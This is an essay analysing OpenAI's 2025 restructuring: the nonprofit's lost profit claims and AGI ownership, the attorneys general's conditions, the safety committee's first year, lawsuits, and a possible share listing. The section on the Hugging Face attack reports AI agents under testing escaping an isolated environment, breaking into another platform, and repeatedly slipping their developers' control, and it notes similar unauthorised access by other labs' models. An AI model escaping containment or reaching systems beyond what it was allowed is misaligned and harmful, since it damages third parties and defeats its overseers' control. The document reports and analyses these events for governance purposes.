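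The warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price, was supposed to restore some of the future gains the nonprofit had lost. It pays if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at closing, so if the number of shares stayed the same, the company would have to be worth more than about $5 trillion. In the example, the nonprofit would lose out at company values between $1.35 trillion and $5 trillion, and the warrant would not help. At $10 trillion, the warrant would have to raise the nonprofit's share of the company from 26% to 90% to make up the difference. OpenAI promises "significant additional equity" but has not disclosed how much.

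The campaign feared that a 15-year deadline would give the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when the public needed caution, and might bias the committee's decisions about releases. OpenAI's description makes that fear somewhat less pressing, because the payment depends on the share price when the warrant expires, so a quick rise that later reversed would earn nothing. The nonprofit still profits from growth, as it does through its ordinary shares.

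The example leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- OpenAI has not published the total of the capped claims. New investors would have added to it under the old structure, just as new shares dilute the nonprofit under the new one. The campaign estimated that a $122 billion funding round in March 2026 cut the stake to about 22.3%, worth $190 billion, if all the shares sold were new.
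- The nonprofit also had a capped stake of its own, which press reports in 2023 put at about 2%.
- It can sell ordinary shares long before investors would have reached their caps, and money spent before AGI arrives might do more for the mission than a larger sum afterwards.
- The company might not have reached the same value under both structures.

Both attorneys general had financial advisers examine the deal, according to 80,000 Hours, but the public can't check the result without the caps and the terms of the warrant. According to California's memorandum, Bonta relied on information from OpenAI, including its representation that the terms were financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit.

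### Who owns AGI

The nonprofit's loss of AGI ownership was simpler and arguably more serious. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), the April letter, explained that the nonprofit could have used AGI in whatever way most benefited humanity, for example by subsidising access or handing control to a government body. The nonprofit could also have decided not to sell AGI at all, but under the October 2025 terms, the PBC can sell it like any other product. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology run to 2032 and now include AGI. Microsoft may also pursue AGI independently.

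The committee could still stop OpenAI from releasing an AGI it judged unsafe, but it has no comparable power to decide who should benefit from a safe one. Its approval right also covers only the PBC's actions, so it may not apply to a product that Microsoft builds with technology Microsoft has already licensed.

In May, the campaign had set aside its demands on the profit cap and AGI ownership to concentrate on mission priority. That probably did not change the outcome, since OpenAI had already announced the end of the caps and investors had made funding depend on a simpler structure. Not For Private Gain conceded that nonprofit ownership of AGI would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's hopes of going public.

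### OpenAI's case for the change

OpenAI argued that the old structure endangered the mission by leaving it short of money. Its lawyers told Bonta in May 2025 that GPT-3, a model from 2020, had needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion. The lawyers wrote that if OpenAI fell behind, AGI might end up with a few people and companies that had no charitable mission. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (Lovely, 2025) questioned the claim that the structure had driven many investors away, because Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI's October 2024 funding round was oversubscribed. The claim and the report could both be true if the investors who stayed expected the structure to change.

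On 5 May the company gave a separate reason for dropping the caps, saying that they had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate but not in a world with many AGI companies. Competition does make it less likely that any one company becomes valuable enough to exceed its cap. But a cap that investors expect never to reach should cost them little, so their eagerness to remove it suggests that some thought they might reach it. They may instead have disliked an unfamiliar financial arrangement, which is what OpenAI told the court in Musk's case.

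*Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) presented the result as good for both the nonprofit and the company. Taylor said the nonprofit would have major resources before AGI arrived, its wealth would grow with the company, and it would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health and to technical work on making society resilient to AI. The resilience work fits the mission better than the general philanthropy in the December 2024 plan. Taylor also said that talks with the attorneys general had led to several changes that left OpenAI better off.

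OpenAI's case is strongest on ordinary shares and weakest on control. The April signatories complained that the company never explained why simplifying its finances required sidelining the nonprofit, and its later fundraising supports their complaint. OpenAI raised its $122 billion in March 2026 with the mission-only safety rule and the committee's powers in force. Investors evidently accepted both, and they might have accepted a broader rule too.

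### Three baselines, three verdicts

Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that the deal was certainly better than the December 2024 plan, harder to call great compared with the status quo, and "just a bad deal" compared with what OpenAI should have been. The campaign's written judgments also depend on the comparison. In November 2025 it called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal but still contrary to the mission. By September 2026 it was calling the restructuring "a major loss for the public".

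The outcome is much better than the December 2024 plan, because the nonprofit kept powers over safety that it would have lost. But compared with the 2019 structure, the public lost on nearly every point the campaign had raised. The main exceptions are the stricter wording on safety and the attorneys general's regular meetings. Those meetings may produce more supervision in practice than the broad authority the attorneys general had before.

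Public Citizen rejected the comparison with the 2019 structure because it thought the nonprofit's control existed only on paper. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that this had been true since at least November 2023. In a separate statement, Public Citizen called the nonprofit "little more than a rubber stamp" and wanted it dissolved. A former OpenAI employee likewise told Lovely that Altman's loyalists dominated the board. On the day the deal closed, Public Citizen's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’* described the deal as an attempt to entrench a nonprofit at the for-profit's "beck and call".

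On this view, the conditions might even do harm. Weissman argued that the arrangement would shield the company from the shareholders who normally hold managers to account. The campaign similarly acknowledged that if the nonprofit's directors were loyal to the PBC, their special voting power would mainly protect them from large investors such as Microsoft.

Public Citizen was right that legal control had not produced much visible independence, but it undervalued rights that nobody had used for a while. OpenAI needed the two attorneys general not to object because the nonprofit had formal control, and they used that leverage to obtain all the 2025 conditions. If the old board really was a rubber stamp, the public gave up little working oversight in October 2025 and gained some specific, enforceable promises. But it also gave up the legal basis for demanding much more, including the claim to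 profits above the cap, which did not depend on the board's independence in the same way.

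## What does the case show about charity law as a way to govern an AI company?

The 2025 conditions have been in force for just over a year. In its November statement, Not For Private Gain named five signs that would show whether OpenAI was taking its new structure seriously:

1. Directors who sit on both boards keep their two sets of duties apart.
2. The nonprofit appoints a new, independent director with relevant expertise.
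3. The nonprofit appoints an independent and qualified chief executive.
4. The Safety and Security Committee gets full-time staff and outside experts.
5. OpenAI tells the public more.

### The first year under the conditions

The new director is the only thing OpenAI clearly delivered. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, only to the nonprofit's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October 2026, said the timing looked like a public relations move during an uproar over safety. That may have been the motive, but Christiano has the expertise the campaign had asked for.

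The appointment satisfies Delaware's condition that two directors serve only on the nonprofit's board. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is worded slightly differently and refers to "at least one current NFP director" besides the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. On a strict reading, a director already in office in October 2025 should have given up a seat on the PBC's board. The *Report Card* doesn't raise this and accepts that OpenAI met the requirement.

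Christiano and Kolter are only two of eleven directors. The other nine also sit on the PBC's board, so the two can argue for removing a PBC director but can't outvote the others. In July, OpenAI had added the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and Not For Private Gain pointed out that both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether directors keep their duties separate, but the directors' investments give some reason for doubt. According to the *Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the deal with California. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held personal stakes in Cerebras. The *Report Card* calls this self-dealing. The stakes do show a conflict of interest, but such a contract doesn't by itself breach the memorandum,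 which requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies and doesn't ban deals like this one. Whether OpenAI complied depends on how the directors without stakes handled the decision.

The *Report Card* is a partisan source. Its authors probably belong to EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that had wanted OpenAI's assets moved to an independent nonprofit. They cite a May 2026 letter to Bonta as their own, and the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, describes a letter from that coalition asking Bonta to revisit the agreement. Some of their claims go further than the evidence:

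- They write that OpenAI dropped safety from its mission. Fortune (2026) traced that change to the mission statement on OpenAI's tax forms. The legal mission is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and the memorandum kept it unchanged.
- They write that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring. Their own longer account spreads the four over roughly two years, so at least some closures came before the deal.
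- They write that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff the Safety and Security Committee properly. It contains no such clause. It obliges the PBC to provide whatever the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

That last provision makes the committee's lack of visible staff harder to excuse. In September 2026 the campaign found no public evidence that anyone worked full time on overseeing the PBC, although the nonprofit had hired people to give away money. The nonprofit also had not appointed a chief executive. The PBC has no right to refuse a reasonable request for staff, so if the committee has too few, the nonprofit's board has probably not insisted on more.

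The best evidence that the committee is more than a rubber stamp came from Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Kolter said the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. But the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why, and some of the delays may predate the 2025 conditions.

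OpenAI has disclosed little else about the committee. The PBC's first annual report on its mission was due around the end of October. The campaign wanted it to explain what OpenAI counts as a safety and security decision, whether the committee had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon, and how OpenAI would carry out the stop-and-assist commitment. The memorandum requires only that public reports "demonstrate" progress towards the mission, which leaves OpenAI to choose the evidence. Ebrahim (2026), a Tufts University scholar, identifies this as a general weakness of PBCs, whose boards decide both how to weigh competing interests and what to report about them.

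### Enforcement after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The campaign called the incident the most significant test yet of the new arrangements, because safety and security is the one area where the mission must come first. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. By September, the public still did not know whether the committee had heard about earlier warning signs.

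State officials moved quickly. Bonta opened an investigation in September and at the end of the month subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about the security of its models and the risks they pose (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Jennings's department had served its own subpoena by early November (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Delaware's subpoena does not show that Jennings is enforcing the 2025 conditions, because a state can investigate an incident like this without authority over charities. Alabama's attorney general, for example, had subpoenaed OpenAI in August under consumer protection law (MLex, *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

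California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the nonprofit and the PBC, but its title page cites only the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards, and that its testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

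The complaint's introduction makes the state's case without relying on the memorandum or the nonprofit's charitable duties. It refers to the two defendants together as "OpenAI" and accuses them of the same conduct. A charity-law case would have had to separate them, since it would depend on what the nonprofit's directors should have made the company do. Bonta could still bring charity law into the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that break other laws. The memorandum doesn't stop him from using either route, since one clause says that it does not determine either side's rights in other litigation.

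A prosecutor might reasonably prefer the other laws. The mission-only rule binds the PBC's directors, but much of what went wrong in the summer involved employees. According to the campaign's review, staff who linked suspicious activity to a test in June advised that stopping it "was not required", and OpenAI resumed testing in July after a server crash. To prove a breach of the rule, Bonta would probably need evidence that the directors themselves made a safety decision and gave weight to money. Proving that the nonprofit breached its duties would require evidence of what the committee knew and failed to do. A claim that OpenAI misled the public or created a nuisance depends much more on what the company said and did.

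The lawsuit also casts doubt on the usefulness of the state's information rights. The memorandum entitles Bonta's office to regular meetings and to "timely information" about OpenAI's operations. Yet the complaint accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The office did learn from OpenAI that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but complains that OpenAI would not give details of all the incidents. If this account is right, a general promise of information did little to keep the state informed once the company faced legal liability. A specific duty to report safety incidents to the state by a deadline might have worked better.

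OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with Bonta's office. His complaint has some merit, since the campaign itself noted that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though it thought OpenAI's case was arguably the most serious. The reply would be weaker under charity law, because OpenAI's nonprofit accepted a duty to humanity that its competitors do not have.

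Because the nonprofit is a named defendant, a court could make it pay penalties out of charitable assets that Bonta is also responsible for protecting. Penalties on the PBC would affect the nonprofit too, but only by reducing the value of its shares.

### What charity law added

The two attorneys general could use existing charity law for the 2025 conditions, without waiting for a new AI law. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI bill by November 2026, even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported one. Charity law also let the attorneys general act before anyone had been harmed, whereas the lawsuit over Hugging Face came four months after the attack.

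Charity law also covered OpenAI's internal decisions. California's AI safety law, SB 53, can penalize a company for not following its own published safety framework. To comply, OpenAI wrote a new framework in May 2026 that the campaign considers weaker than OpenAI's older, voluntary one. Under the new framework OpenAI "may" seek outside input, whereas in the old one it promised to work with third parties. The new framework also mostly covers models deployed outside the company, but the Hugging Face attack involved models that were still being tested. The committee has authority over both the development and the deployment of models, so on paper the 2025 conditions deal with this kind of risk better than the new framework does.

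The officials secured that authority because OpenAI needed them not to object. Otherwise, charity law would have given them only a right to sue, with an uncertain chance of winning, as Delaware's defeat in *Oberly* suggests. They used their temporary bargaining power to obtain lasting rights, including notice of major changes and a named court for disputes. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that the officials' consent depends on OpenAI meeting the conditions and that they kept the right to go to court. Jennings has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

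The threat is less credible now than it was in 2025. OpenAI has completed the restructuring and raised money based on it, and a court would probably hesitate to undo it over a missed report or an unstaffed committee. Smaller remedies, such as an order to comply, are more realistic.

### Who it can't reach, and who can't use it

This approach works only on companies that a charity controls, which is its most obvious limit. No charity controls Anthropic, for example, so attorneys general could not have used charity law to demand a similar safety committee from it. The OpenAI dispute may even make such structures rarer, because founders of AI companies can now see how hard it is to leave charitable control. Consumer protection law covers far more companies and gives many more officials a role. Only two attorneys general negotiated the restructuring conditions, while *42 state AGs probe OpenAI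 days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of 42 was investigating OpenAI in June 2026 over user safety, data practices and child protection.

The outcome also depends on how those two officials use their discretion. When Bonta's office declined to join Musk's lawsuit in 2025, it said that Musk had not shown how joining would benefit the public and that he seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes, Reuters reported. That decision was reasonable, but the same discretion lets an attorney general ignore a well-founded complaint, and the public has no easy way to challenge the choice.

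Paying for oversight is also a problem. The nonprofit must reimburse California for experts only when they review the major transactions that require advance notice. The memorandum provides no money for checking whether the committee does its job or whether the PBC's directors ignore profit in safety decisions. The attorney general's office, which has many other cases, must pay for that continuing work itself, although expert help would probably matter most there.

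The dispute ended in a negotiated deal, so no court ruled on the campaign's main legal arguments. It remains unsettled whether a charity founded to develop AGI safely may exchange its ownership of AGI and its claim to profits above the cap for ordinary shares. Officials who face a similar conversion can copy the 2025 conditions, but they can't cite a judgment that requires them. However, a court might have ruled for OpenAI and left the public with neither the conditions nor a helpful precedent. The states' legal position had weaknesses, so accepting a deal was defensible, even if the states could have asked for more.

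Legal scholars have disagreed about how much these duties matter. Gad Weiss expects investors and Altman to keep some control whatever is in the documents. Michael Dorff, who co-wrote the May letter, thought the exact wording of directors' duties important enough to ask two states to change it. The first year offers some support for both views. Kolter's committee used its formal powers and apparently met no resistance, which is hard to explain if the documents are irrelevant. But no wording in the certificate can make the people who control the nonprofit want to use those powers well, and they have not visibly built the staff they would need to do so.

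### Musk's lawsuit as a test of private enforcement

Musk's case shows how unusual a private plaintiff must be to enforce a charity's promises. He argued that his donations had a specific charitable purpose and came with two terms, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers thought the evidence unclear but let him go to trial on his accusation that OpenAI had breached a promise to operate as a charitable trust, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

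Few people other than Musk could have brought this claim. Most members of the public gave OpenAI nothing, and most donors could not pay for years of litigation against it. Musk could, partly because he is extremely rich, and he also owned a rival company that stood to gain if OpenAI lost. Enforcement that relies on such plaintiffs will tend to protect the mission when a competitor's interests coincide with it.

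After the October 2025 deal, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff vowed to keep fighting the restructuring in court and said the attorneys general could not "sanitize" OpenAI's conduct (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025). Musk's lawsuit had not unwound the restructuring by November 2026, when California sued the nonprofit and the PBC that the deal had created.

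The private lawsuit exposed a good deal of information. Kolter's account of the delayed models came out at the trial, and so did much of what the *Report Card* says about directors' investments. Ten state attorneys general have since asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public, according to the *Report Card*. The public learned more from the lawsuit, at least about the committee's work, than from what OpenAI had volunteered under the conditions.

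### Whether the conditions would survive a share listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026, and the campaign's September review cited reports that it was planning the offering for 2027 or sooner. A listing would not end the conditions, because the safety rule is in the PBC's certificate and the memorandum lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it. But the memorandum doesn't give California a veto over a listing, and it requires notice only if the listing changes who controls the PBC or falls under another of the specified changes. If OpenAI left the nonprofit's special shares untouched, it could probably go public without triggering that clause.

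The committee's approval right rests on a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC. OpenAI must promptly send California any material amendment to that contract, but the memorandum does not expressly give California the power to block one. The campaign has asked OpenAI to confirm publicly that the committee's rights and the nonprofit's power over the PBC's board will remain in place after the listing.

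EyesOnOpenAI has asked Bonta to get an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the sale, and to review whether the governance conditions protect them. A valuation would be useful because the public still can't judge the exchange of the profit cap for shares. Bonta has less bargaining power than in 2025, because OpenAI no longer needs him to agree not to object. But OpenAI has reason to settle disputes with the state where it is headquartered before it sells shares, and Bonta's pending lawsuit may give him back some leverage.

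Going public could weaken the mission in practice. Directors would answer to many more investors, who could sell their shares if safety decisions delayed products, and a falling share price would reduce the nonprofit's wealth. The mission-only rule forbids directors from considering these financial effects in safety decisions, but an outsider would struggle to prove that they had broken it.

A listing would also make one kind of private enforcement much easier. To sue over how the directors balance competing interests, shareholders would need a stake of only $2 million, rather than 2% of the company, which is now worth well over $10 billion. A foundation or a group of former employees could afford that, and could try to hold the directors to the safety rule without waiting for an attorney general. Investors who thought the directors gave profit too little weight could also sue at that threshold,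 though the safety rule would give the directors a strong defence.
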